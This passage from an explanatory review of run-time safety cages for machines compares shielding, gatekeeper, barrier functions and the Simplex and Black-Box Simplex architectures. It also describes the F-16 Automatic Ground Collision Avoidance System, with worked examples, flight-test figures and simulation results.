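| What happens to an unsafe command | The backup policy replaces it | The machine continues its last committed plan | The closest permitted command replaces it |

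### Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the primary controller's command in every state where shielding does. Both methods test plans in the same way, and the plans that gatekeeper tests include the one that shielding tests. If that plan passes, gatekeeper has at least one valid plan and lets the primary controller continue. The result assumes that both cages use the same model and backup policy, and that gatekeeper searches at least one interval ahead.

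The converse is false. Suppose a car 4 m long is approaching a junction 15 m across at 10 m/s and must not stop inside it. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. When its front is 10 m from the junction, the two cages test these plans:

- **Drive on for 0.1 s, then brake.** The car stops with its front 1 m inside the junction. This is the only plan shielding tests, so it refuses the command, and the car brakes to a stop at the line.
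- **Drive on for 2 s, then brake.** The car covers 20 m before braking and 10 m while braking. It stops with its rear 1 m past the far side of the junction. If gatekeeper's search extends to 2 s, it finds this plan and lets the car cross.

The shielded car would then be stuck at the line, because any command to pull away, followed by braking 0.1 s later, would leave it slightly inside the junction.

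Crossing requires more trust in the prediction, because halfway across, the car controlled by gatekeeper can no longer brake at once without stopping in the junction. Its safety depends on the junction and the road beyond staying clear for four seconds, as forecast, and on the car following the plan that passed the check. In the original version of gatekeeper, the machine therefore follows the committed path rather than new commands from the primary controller.

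Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for backup control barrier functions. If a barrier-function cage leaves the command unchanged both in a state and in all nearby states of its safe set, gatekeeper does too. The proof does not apply at the edge of the region where the cage leaves the command unchanged, because the primary controller might be acceptable there for an instant but not for any length of time.

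### How the methods compare in simulation

Kim and colleagues also ran all three methods on two tasks. In the first, a robot had to drive down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could avoid the obstacle only in a pocket in the side wall, and the backup policy was to drive there and wait. In the second task, a car with a detailed tyre model drove along a five-lane road. Its own lane was clear, another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the backup policy was to change to an empty lane beyond that one.

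| Task | Method | Time under the primary controller | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallway | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Road | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Road | Shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
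| Road | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, shielding and the barrier function sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle's first pass and then set off, because it could still reach safety by switching later. On the road, shielding and the barrier function made the car change lanes when it could have driven straight on, because their checks depended on the lane change being possible.

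The extra computation need not take extra time, because each switching time can be tested independently. When Kim and colleagues ran these tests in parallel, gatekeeper's average computation time in the hallway fell from 10.86 to 1.30 ms.

These figures show that the difference can be large, but not how large it would be in ordinary use. Each is an average over only five trials, and in both tasks switching early is worse than switching late, which favors gatekeeper. The methods might behave much more alike on an open road with a car that can always brake. Panagou is also an author of both gatekeeper and the review.

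### How far ahead to simulate

Chen and colleagues prove that a longer horizon never shrinks the implicit safe set and can enlarge it, provided the backup policy keeps the machine in the backup set once it is there. With a horizon of zero, the implicit safe set is just the backup set. Bastani tested this case on the cart and pole by removing the part of the backup policy that returns the cart to the backup set. The pole stayed up, but the cart barely moved.

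The horizon limits the car's speed. If the backup set contains only standstill and the cage simulates 3 s of braking at 5 m/s², the simulated car can stop in time only from 15 m/s or less. The cage would keep the car from going faster, even on an empty road. The second request in the earlier example would have led to 22 m/s, from which the car needs 4.4 s to stop.

The gatekeeper algorithm has a second horizon, which limits how late the switch can be. Kim and colleagues warn that if this horizon is too short, or the tested switching times are too far apart, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding. In the junction example, a limit of 1 s would have ruled out every plan that gets the car across. In the hallway, the team let the robot follow the primary controller for up to 10 s and then simulated 12 s of the backup policy, so a plan could cover up to 22 s.

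Such long forecasts are plausible for a robot in a simulated corridor, where the obstacle moves in a known way. On a real road, other drivers can do many things in 22 s. Because long forecasts are less reliable, some cages check many possible paths instead of one. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) does this for shielding, and *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) does it for gatekeeper.

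### What happens between the simulated moments

A computer simulates a path as a series of separate points, so it could miss a rule broken between two of them. With a point every 0.1 s, a drone flying at 20 m/s moves 2 m between points. Two consecutive points could fall on opposite sides of a thin wall without either touching it.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that checking separate points does not strictly prove that the machine stays in the safe set, though they consider it sufficient for most practical purposes. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) includes a formal guarantee with the same limitation. The guarantee is that the machine under its backup controller stays within a particular set at the sampled times, so a further argument is needed to cover the intervals between them.

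To avoid missing a collision between time steps, engineers can use smaller steps, which require more computation, or add a safety margin. The drone is never more than 0.05 s from a simulated point, so at 20 m/s it is never more than 1 m from one. If the cage treats the wall as 1 m thicker on each side, a path whose simulated points all avoid the thickened wall cannot pass through the real one. Chen and colleagues note that engineers can bound the error in the same general way for other machines if they know how quickly the machine's state can change.

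### Switching back and forth

A cage also needs a rule for when to return control. Hobbs and colleagues call a cage "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the danger condition no longer holds, and "latched" if it keeps control until a separate release condition is met.

In the braking example, suppose the cage is unlatched and the primary controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s². After 3 s of braking, the car is moving at 6 m/s with 9.25 m left. Accelerating for half a second and then braking to a stop would take only 8.15 m, so the cage accepts the command. Half a second later, it rejects the next one and brakes again. The car continues to lurch towards the obstacle until it stops 5 cm away. It satisfies the rule throughout, but the ride would be uncomfortable, and a small error in the model could have caused a collision.

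Engineers call this rapid switching "chatter". Hobbs and colleagues point out that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and alarm passengers. One remedy is hysteresis, where the cage requires a larger margin to return control than to take it. If this car had to stop completely before the cage accepted another command, it would first stop 5.65 m from the obstacle. Another remedy is to blend the two commands near the boundary. Barrier functions avoid most of the problem because they change the command gradually, but they need more computation and a backup policy smooth enough for the cage to calculate the sensitivities.

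A latched cage has the opposite problem, since it can keep control long after the danger has passed. Bastani illustrates the case for returning control early with a walking robot, which can start running again once it has slowed down enough to be safe, without stopping first.

### Judging safety by a manoeuvre that may never happen

All three methods can refuse a harmless command, as with the needless lane changes on the simulated road. Kim and colleagues attribute this to "safety evaluation on backup", meaning that the cage tests the backup manoeuvre even when the machine will not need it.

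A cage is partly meant to be this cautious, because engineers do not trust the primary controller enough to rely on it, even if it would probably behave well. But a weak backup policy makes the cage restrict the machine more than safety requires, because the cage refuses many commands that a stronger backup would make acceptable. Switching to the backup later, as in gatekeeper, helps only if the later switch would still be safe.

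Planning for several outcomes from the start can also reduce unnecessary interventions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car approaching an intersection where another vehicle may either yield or turn across its path. A reactive system follows its normal plan until it detects the turn, then switches to a fallback. A proactive system plans a shared first stretch of road with two continuations, one that drives through and one that stops, and chooses between them once the other driver's intention is clear. The car drives the shared stretch in a way that keeps both options open, so it is less likely to need a sudden intervention.

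Zheng and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary because run-time checks ensure that the branching plan remains feasible. The planner has to predict what other people might do, while a simulation of braking for a stationary obstacle mainly has to predict how the car will behave.

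## How has this worked in fighter aircraft?

The US Air Force has used a safety cage of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It is meant to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The pilot is the primary controller, an automatic pull-up is the backup policy, and the rule is to stay above the terrain.

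The Air Force had already tried warnings and training. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to halve their fatal aircraft accidents. Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (2016) reports that a safety council then concluded that training had done all it could to prevent this kind of crash and that further progress needed a technical solution.

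### The May 2016 recovery

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g). As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft (5,200 m) to below 8,000 ft (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The F-16 came out of the dive less than 3,000 ft (900 m) above the ground.

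The student later said that he woke to the instructor's voice, saw the ground coming and began to pull up. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the automatic recovery had already begun by then. A warning system alone would have depended on him waking up in time.

### Comparing a simulated pull-up with a map

Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted flight path with a profile of the terrain ahead, built from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

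The model predicts the path the aircraft would take during the recovery, as the braking simulations do for the car. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing by the project's NASA manager, divides this path into three phases. The model first continues the aircraft's current motion through a short delay, then simulates the autopilot's roll and pull, and finally extends the path into a climb. It accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

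The force of the pull largely determines how long the cage can wait. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and speed v, and pulls n g with its wings level, the height it loses before it is flying level is roughly

h = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This simple version assumes constant speed and leaves out the delay and the roll. For a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s (about 490 knots), it gives the following figures.

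| Pull | Height lost | When the pull must begin, compared with 5 g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 g | 229 m | 1.2 s later |
| 5 g | 450 m | – |
| 3 g | 871 m | 2.4 s earlier |
| 2 g | 1,637 m | 6.7 s earlier |

The F-16 can pull more than 5 g. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, explains that the designers chose less than the maximum because the pilot may already have lost consciousness from high g.

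The software compares the simulated path with a terrain profile. To build the profile, it selects a fan-shaped or circular area around the expected path, collects the stored elevation points inside it and sorts them by distance. It keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a single line. The result errs towards safety, but Gahan points out that a valley inside the scanned area disappears from the profile. A pilot who intends to fly through that valley may get an unnecessary recovery.

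### Buffers for terrain data

Elevation data are a grid of points, about 90 m apart in one widely used format, so a peak between two points may be missing from the map. The aircraft's estimate of its position also has some error.

Engineers can allow for this by raising every terrain point by a fixed amount. This is easy to compute but gives little protection against steep terrain. Raising the ground by 60 m moves a 45-degree slope 60 m closer to the aircraft, but an 80-degree slope only about 11 m closer. A time buffer helps with steep terrain. The model projects the aircraft forward along its current course before starting the simulated recovery, so a one-second buffer at 250 m/s adds as much as 250 m in the direction of travel. The F-16 system uses both kinds of buffer, according to Gahan.

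Map compression can add a further margin. NASA developed a compressed terrain map for Auto GCAS that places each tile above all the elevation points it replaces, so compression errors only make the ground seem too high. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) found that the map was mostly about 15 ft (5 m) higher than a more detailed one in one region of southern California.

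### Why preventing collisions came last

Skoog lists three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last on the collision avoidance system's list of priorities because a pilot is no worse off if the system fails to prevent a crash than without the system, while a false activation can endanger a pilot who was safe. Too many unnecessary activations also lead pilots to switch the system off, and then it can't prevent any crashes. Hook and colleagues note that pilots had already ignored or disabled older warning systems because of false alarms.

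LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose numerical limits that reflect a similar order of priorities for small civilian aircraft. They would tolerate a failure to clear the terrain up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Their limits for a false activation that creates a risk of collision are 10 times stricter near airports (once in 10,000 hours) and 100 times stricter in cruise (once in 100,000 hours).

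LeClair and colleagues also use the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes into terrain without the system. With it, ten crashes happen in conditions it was not designed for, five happen despite a recovery attempt, and the system causes one new crash, so the risk ratio is 16/100, or 0.16. A ratio below one means fewer crashes overall, but the ratio counts a crash the system causes the same as one it fails to prevent. LeClair and colleagues therefore want designers to separately minimise the crashes the system causes, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a safety system contributed to fatal accidents.

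### Nuisance and the pilot's reaction time

LeClair and colleagues use "nuisance activation" to mean an inappropriate or unnecessary intervention by a system that is working as designed. To avoid such interventions, Auto GCAS has to wait until after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

Engineers measure this margin as available reaction time, the number of seconds the aircraft could continue on its present course before a recovery would come too late. Skoog prefers it to distance because it accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance. At a height of 500 m, an aircraft in level flight over a plain has plenty of time, but one in the dive described above would have less than a third of a second to begin the 5 g pull.

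The same measure, reaction time, also made the flight tests safer. The crews flew at real mountains, and engineers simulated every run beforehand. Initial runs left at least four seconds to react. For runs that recreated accidents, the crews reduced this to three seconds, then two, then a minimum of 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. LeClair and colleagues report that Air Force testers regard margins below 2.5 seconds as high risk and require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system for margins below 1.5 seconds.

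By 2009, more than 40 evaluation pilots had flown the experimental F-16 used to develop the technology, and it had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries in 22 years. In 1995 the system saved the test aircraft. Skoog describes a test plan for the version intended for service that covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and inverted flight.

Pilots can still override the system. For civilian aircraft, LeClair and colleagues want a distinctive signal when a recovery begins, partly so that a startled pilot does not disconnect the system while it is preventing a crash. They also want the pilot to be able to disconnect it immediately if the recovery is a mistake.

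### Checking the cage's inputs

Auto GCAS could cause an accident if it acted on false data about the aircraft's position or motion. In the design Skoog presents, the software therefore checks the integrity of its data before it decides to intervene, and again before the autopilot begins the manoeuvre. LeClair and colleagues consider such monitoring the most important part of the system after flight-path prediction. If position, altitude or airspeed data become too inaccurate, they want the system to switch to standby. This leaves the pilot without protection, but it is consistent with putting "do no harm" first.

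LeClair and colleagues compare this risk with that of an existing function that prevents stalls. If ice blocks its airspeed sensor, that function may push the nose down when the aircraft is not stalling, whereas a mistaken Auto GCAS command would normally cause an unnecessary climb. They would limit the damage further by keeping the autopilot independent, so that it turns and climbs only at its normal rates whatever Auto GCAS commands.

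Hook and colleagues fed recorded civilian flights into a ground collision avoidance system. In one recording, data errors made the recorded altitude drop almost to zero twice within seconds, and the system commanded a recovery both times. Such errors affected fewer than 1% of the recordings.

Missing map data can be worse than wrong sensor data, because nothing appears dangerous. Gahan describes a Norwegian C-130J transport that hit a mountain in Sweden, killing all five people on board. Its terrain warning system had no elevation data north of 60 degrees latitude, where the crew was flying. Gahan argues that a working automatic system could easily have avoided the mountain, but it would have needed a better map than the one on board.

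### The record in service

Gahan credits Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s between 2014 and 2018. Defence Blog reported that Lockheed Martin's count had reached ten pilots and nine F-16s by May 2020. By 2022 the company counted eleven F-16 pilots and one F-22 pilot saved, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The 2022 totals are now four years old, so the current number may be higher.

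The Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 saves by Auto GCAS, while Lockheed Martin counted one. Both counted a June 2020 incident in Alaska, in which a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft almost upside down and was diving at about 600 mph when the system recovered it. The Safety Center also counted two incidents over water. In 2021, Auto GCAS took control of an aircraft diving at about 800 mph. In 2016, it only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up. Lockheed Martin excluded both because of an internal review by the Defense Department.

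To count a save, investigators have to judge what the pilot would have done without the system. This is easy if the pilot was unconscious but much harder if the pilot responded to an alert. It is harder still with the F-22 version, which has no moving terrain profile. An aircraft can trigger a recovery well above the ground because the system enforces a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets.

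The system reached the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Popular Science described the Alaska recovery as the only completely confirmed save of a stealth fighter, a category that includes the F-35. At that time, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had the system.

Hook and colleagues state that no aircraft with Auto GCAS installed had crashed into terrain while under a pilot's control, but their source is from 2021. The claim also covers only this type of accident, so a crash after an engine failure, for example, would not normally count.

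This is strong evidence that the method can work outside a laboratory, but it comes from unusually favourable conditions. The primary controller was a human pilot who was trying to avoid the ground and rarely came close to it. A learned controller might reach the edge of the envelope far more often. The pilot could also override a mistaken recovery, and an aircraft without a pilot would need some other safeguard.

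Terrain is also easy to predict because it does not move. Avoiding another aircraft is harder, and the escape manoeuvre might fly the aircraft into the ground. In 2016, Thuloweit reported that Air Force testers were working on a combined system that would take the terrain into account while avoiding other aircraft.

### Several escape paths for less agile aircraft

The F-16 system simulates only one manoeuvre, because a fighter can climb away from most terrain. A transport aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge that it could still turn away from. Gahan counts 31 crashes into terrain, with 438 deaths, over the life of the C-130 transport.

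If such an aircraft had only the straight pull-up, the cage would have to intervene very early, as the figures for a 2 g pull suggest. Multi-path versions simulate several manoeuvres at once, typically a straight climb and turns to each side. A state is inside the envelope if at least one of them would succeed, so the implicit safe set is the union of the safe sets for the individual manoeuvres. The cage waits until the last workable manoeuvre is about to become unavailable, then flies it. Adding a manoeuvre can enlarge the set but never shrink it, though it gives the computer more paths to simulate.

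Trombetta tested versions with three and five paths on a Learjet modified to imitate less agile aircraft. When every path led to a collision with the terrain or its safety buffer, the software chose the one with the longest time before impact. Comparison with mathematically optimal escape routes suggested that three paths would be enough if all of them included a climb. Trombetta also recommended that the software keep checking the terrain during the escape, because the chosen path might turn out to be wrong.

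Gahan's later version, also flown on the Learjet, had five paths and a more detailed model of the aircraft. It updated its predictions up to 12.5 times a second and added 200 ft (60 m) to the terrain height. It predicted 30 seconds ahead, and its prediction errors exceeded the test team's limit. Even so, at the fastest update rate the aircraft cleared the terrain in every case tested, and the system showed no tendency towards nuisance activations.

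The result is limited because Gahan measured clearance from the stored map, using the aircraft's own estimate of its position, so the tests did not reveal errors in either. The Learjet's automatic throttle was also too inconsistent to use, so the pilot had to advance the throttles by hand during each escape.

### Trials for small civilian aircraft

Small private aircraft might benefit most from ground collision avoidance. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that it could prevent about 110 deaths a year in the United States. They evaluated a NASA system for the Federal Aviation Administration on a simulated Cessna 172. The system could choose a straight climb or a climbing turn to the left or right.

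The team flew the simulated Cessna towards the ground from 64,493 random starting conditions over southern California. The system activated 49,804 times, and the aircraft hit the ground in 771 of those cases, a protection rate of 98.45%. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains or near the aircraft's stall speed. Right turns succeeded in 98.78% of cases and left turns in 96.61%, probably because the model predicted left turns less accurately.

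The real rate could be lower, because Hook and colleagues had tuned the run-time model to match the simulated Cessna used in the test. A real aircraft would differ from the model in ways that the simulator did not include.

To measure nuisance activations, they replayed position data broadcast by Cessna 172s near Los Angeles. The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours, and none of the flights had ended in a collision. The system would have activated at least once in 34% of the segments and 6,757 times in all, or about twice per hour. LeClair and colleagues propose a limit of one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours for cruising flight over mountains, and one in ten hours for continuous low flying there.

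Most of the activations came near runways, where a normal landing looks much like an imminent collision. The software already suppressed activations inside rectangles around known runways. In one month of data, this cut the share of segments with an activation from 60% to 34%, but aircraft often triggered the system just before they entered the rectangle. Some pilots were practising emergency landings away from runways, so not every activation was a nuisance. The team also had to estimate each aircraft's bank angle from its recorded movements, which may have added false activations.

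Results from real flights were more encouraging. LeClair and colleagues tested an experimental installation based on the same NASA software in 53 flights and reported few nuisances, including at low level and around airports. They also found critical deficiencies in the software. The flights totaled only 61 hours, so even with no nuisances at all, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours.

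In the simulated collisions, most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50 ft (15 m) buffer, which suggests that the system often intervened earlier than necessary. Hook and colleagues suggest that designers may need to give up some protection to reduce nuisances, which fits the order of priorities that Skoog set out for the fighters.

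## What takes over when a command is refused?

The F-16 system always recovers with the same pull-up, but many machines need other backup policies. Some of the most capable, such as neural networks, are as hard to verify as the controllers they would replace. A cage can still use them if it checks each recovery plan before relying on it.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified primary controller with a verified backup policy and a verified switch. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it in the 1990s as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still uses it as the run-time layer for systems with learned components.

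Before deployment, engineers have to prove that the backup policy keeps the machine safe starting from any state in some region, and that the switch hands over control before the machine leaves that region. If the machine's equations and safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a backup policy and a switch by solving a matrix inequality. Nonlinear machines have no such direct method, which has kept the architecture from wider use, according to Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*.

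A proof that covers too few states makes the machine less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the size of the certified region limits how much freedom the switch can give the primary controller. If engineers could prove that a car's emergency braking works from 15 m/s but not from 20 m/s, the switch would have to limit the car to 15 m/s, even if the brakes would in fact work from 20 m/s.

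### Safe end states

A backup policy has to bring the machine to a state where it can stay. That state depends on the machine.

| Machine | Backup manoeuvre | Safe end state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | Steer to the side of the road and brake | Standing still |
| Hovering drone | Fly to the nearest emergency landing place | On the ground |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Turn into a circle clear of terrain and other aircraft | Loiter circle |
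| Spacecraft near another spacecraft | Fire the thrusters to join a closed path around it | Safe orbit |

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed. It can loiter in a circle instead, but this is safe only while the fuel lasts, so it mainly gains time. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a swarm of such aircraft could fly non-intersecting circles until a human intervenes.

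Stopping does not work for most spacecraft either. Hobbs and colleagues give the equations for a spacecraft that inspects another while keeping a minimum distance from it. By these equations, if the inspector came to rest 500 m directly above a target that circles the Earth every 102 minutes, it would be 3.5 km above the target half an orbit later and almost 19 km behind it after a full orbit. It can stay at rest without thrust only directly ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit.

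The alternative is an ellipse around the target that the inspector can follow without using fuel:

x² + y²/4 = b²

Here x is the inspector's height above or below the target, y is its distance ahead or behind, and b is its closest distance to the target. An ellipse with b of at least 500 m keeps the inspector at least that far away. To be on the smallest such ellipse, an inspector 500 m above the target must be moving backwards relative to it at about 1 m/s. The backup controller in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) steers the inspector to the nearest of these ellipses. A standard controller that drives a machine to a fixed point would not work, because the inspector has to keep moving along the ellipse.

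An exact circular or elliptical path has no width, so even the smallest disturbance pushes the machine off it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend showing that the backup policy steers the machine back, or finding a larger safe region around the path.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for a car's stable, stopped state of acceptable risk, and minimal risk manoeuvre for the action that reaches it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of stopping safely on the hard shoulder. A car that stops in a fast lane avoids whatever is ahead of it, but a driver behind may hit it. Many safety proofs for these manoeuvres assume that other road users behave as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If they don't, the manoeuvre could cause a collision.

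The backup also depends on hardware that may have caused the emergency. One group reviewed by Zheng and colleagues tested a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only the wheel-speed sensors and a steering-gear sensor when all external positioning is lost. Another group planned stops for a car whose power steering has failed, allowing for the little steering force that remains. Mercedes-Benz duplicates parts of the braking and steering in its DRIVE PILOT system so that the car stays controllable if a component fails.

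A backup manoeuvre that is safe on its own can be dangerous in some situations. Hobbs and colleagues list conditions in which Auto GCAS must not begin a recovery, including aerial refuelling and landing. They describe a separate "interlock monitor" that blocks the manoeuvre in such cases. It would also stop a robot from making a sudden escape while attached to another robot.

Some machines have several backup policies that can conflict. An aircraft might need to climb away from the ground while another part of its cage steers it away from restricted airspace. One solution is a single manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, which Hobbs and colleagues say performs better but costs much more to develop. The other is to keep the backups separate and deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Separate backups are easier to verify one by one, but the aircraft may enter the restricted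 airspace while it avoids the ground.

### Returning control

In the earlier braking example, an unlatched cage made the car lurch towards the obstacle. A latched cage keeps control until a release condition is met. The condition might be a fixed time under the backup policy, arrival in a particular state, or a human operator's decision. Auto GCAS latches only until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, while some other systems would need a supervised computer reset. The switch in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control only when the path-following robot is safe and stable.

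The best choice depends partly on why the cage intervened. If an obstacle has moved away, there is little reason to wait. If the primary controller has failed, it will probably propose another unsafe command, and a human may need to find out why. Faults that develop gradually, such as a sensor drifting out of calibration, are harder to handle. Zheng and colleagues warn that these faults can make a machine switch repeatedly between normal and backup modes.

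### Black-Box Simplex

Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to the backup controller. Designers can verify it before deployment, or they can assume nothing about it and check every plan it produces. Sheikhi and colleagues developed the second approach into the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, in which the cage operates without information about the inner workings of either controller.

The cage always stores one sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each cycle has five steps:

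1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller produces a candidate sequence that starts with this command and continues with a recovery.
3. The decision module simulates the candidate. If the candidate is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence. Otherwise, the module keeps the old one.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the machine and deletes it from the store. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and sends it again at every later step.
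5. The machine moves to its next state.

A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the machine breaks no rule while carrying them out and then repeating the last command forever, under any disturbance the model allows. For a car, the last command might be to keep the brakes on.

The earlier car is 60 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. The primary controller commands half a second of acceleration, and the backup controller adds full braking to a stop. In simulation, the car stops 5.65 m short of the obstacle, so the module stores this sequence and lets the car accelerate. At the next check, the primary controller sensibly commands braking, but a bug makes the backup controller release the brakes afterwards. The module rejects this candidate sequence and takes the next command from the stored one, which is full braking. Even if both controllers fail completely from then on, the car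 still stops 5.65 m short.

Black-Box Simplex and gatekeeper both fall back on a stored plan. Gatekeeper can vary only the time at which a given backup policy takes over, while Black-Box Simplex accepts a safe sequence of commands from any source.

### Why both controllers can be wrong

The safety theorem has two conditions. The machine must start with a permanently safe sequence stored, and the decision module must accept only permanently safe sequences. If both hold, the machine never breaks a rule, whatever the two controllers produce.

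Sheikhi and colleagues prove this by induction. Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. At the next check, the module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe one. Either way, the first command leads to a state that breaks no rule, and the remaining commands are permanently safe from that state because they are the rest of a permanently safe sequence. Since the first stored sequence was permanently safe, repeating the argument at each step shows that every later one is too.

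This needs much less preparation than ordinary Simplex because engineers have to find a safe command sequence for one starting state instead of a policy that works from every state the primary controller might reach. For robots that start at rest, the sequence can be a single command not to accelerate. But the proof depends more on the decision module and its model, which must be right every time they accept a sequence.

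### When the cage leaves the primary controller alone

A decision module that refuses every candidate also satisfies the safety theorem, but robots that start at rest would then never move. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency. It gives three conditions under which the machine carries out every command from the primary controller:

- Every command the primary controller proposes is recoverable, meaning that a permanently safe sequence exists from the state it leads to.
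- The backup controller always finds a permanently safe sequence starting with the proposed command if one exists.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence and no others.

The proof is that a safe sequence exists, the backup controller finds one, and the module accepts it, so the sequence's first command goes to the machine. These conditions are much harder to meet than those for safety. Few engineers could show that a neural network never misses a safe sequence, and a real check will usually refuse some safe sequences to allow for error. In practice, engineers have to run tests to find out how often the cage intervenes.

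When there are disturbances, the theorem holds only if a "recoverable" command is one for which a single escape sequence, fixed in advance, works for every possible disturbance. Suppose a gust may push a drone left or right. The drone can escape in either case, but no sequence fixed before the gust works for both.

### Missed deadlines

Simulating a long sequence may take so long that the next command is due before the simulation finishes. If so, the decision module abandons the check and uses the stored sequence, which is still safe. The primary controller can regain control as soon as a later check finishes in time. The decision module also uses the stored sequence if a controller crashes or gets stuck in a loop, although Sheikhi and colleagues also suggest running the controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot stop the decision module from working.

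If checks are late too often, the machine spends much of its time carrying out old recovery plans. A car whose checks never finished would brake to a stop and stay there. Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that the architecture is unsuitable for a system whose checks are often late, though they see an advantage in replacing a difficult safety proof with the simpler problem of making the check fast enough. Their formal model treats the computation in each cycle as instantaneous. In a real cage, computation takes time, so the simulation would have to start from the state the machine will be in when the new command takes effect.

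### Robots crossing a circle

In the first experiment, simulated robots started evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. The primary controller steered the robots towards their targets, and the backup steered them out of the circle. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, and Sheikhi and colleagues made unsafe versions by stopping the optimiser early.

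In a test with seven robots, the backup controller's plan at the eleventh step had two paths that crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. In a test with twelve robots, the module rejected ten candidates. All the robots still reached their targets, and the smallest measured distance between any two was 1.724 units. Robots may have come closer between measurements, because the simulation measured distances every 0.3 s, and two robots approaching each other at top speed get 1.2 units closer in that time.

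The module accepted a sequence if the robots kept their distance throughout and their straight-line paths at the end did not cross. As described, the second test is not quite enough. If two robots are moving in the same direction along parallel lines 0.5 units apart, with the faster one 5 units behind, their paths never cross, but the faster robot will pass within 0.5 units of the other. This may never have happened in the experiment, because the backup sent the robots outwards in different directions, but the safety theorem depends on the test being correct. Calculating how close each pair will come over time would fix the problem.

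The successful twelve-robot run was also unusual. Sheikhi and colleagues later ran each set-up 20 times and recorded the share of robots that reached their targets within 200 steps. They compared the original method with "command blending", in which some robots follow new commands while others follow their stored ones.

| Robots | Reached target, original method | Reached target, with blending |
| --- | --- | --- |
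| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

In the original method, a conflict between two robots sends all the robots back to the stored sequence. They move outwards, return to the primary controller for a few steps, and then meet another conflict. With 13 robots, they ended up almost 32 units from their targets on average, which is more than the 20-unit diameter of the circle in the earlier runs.

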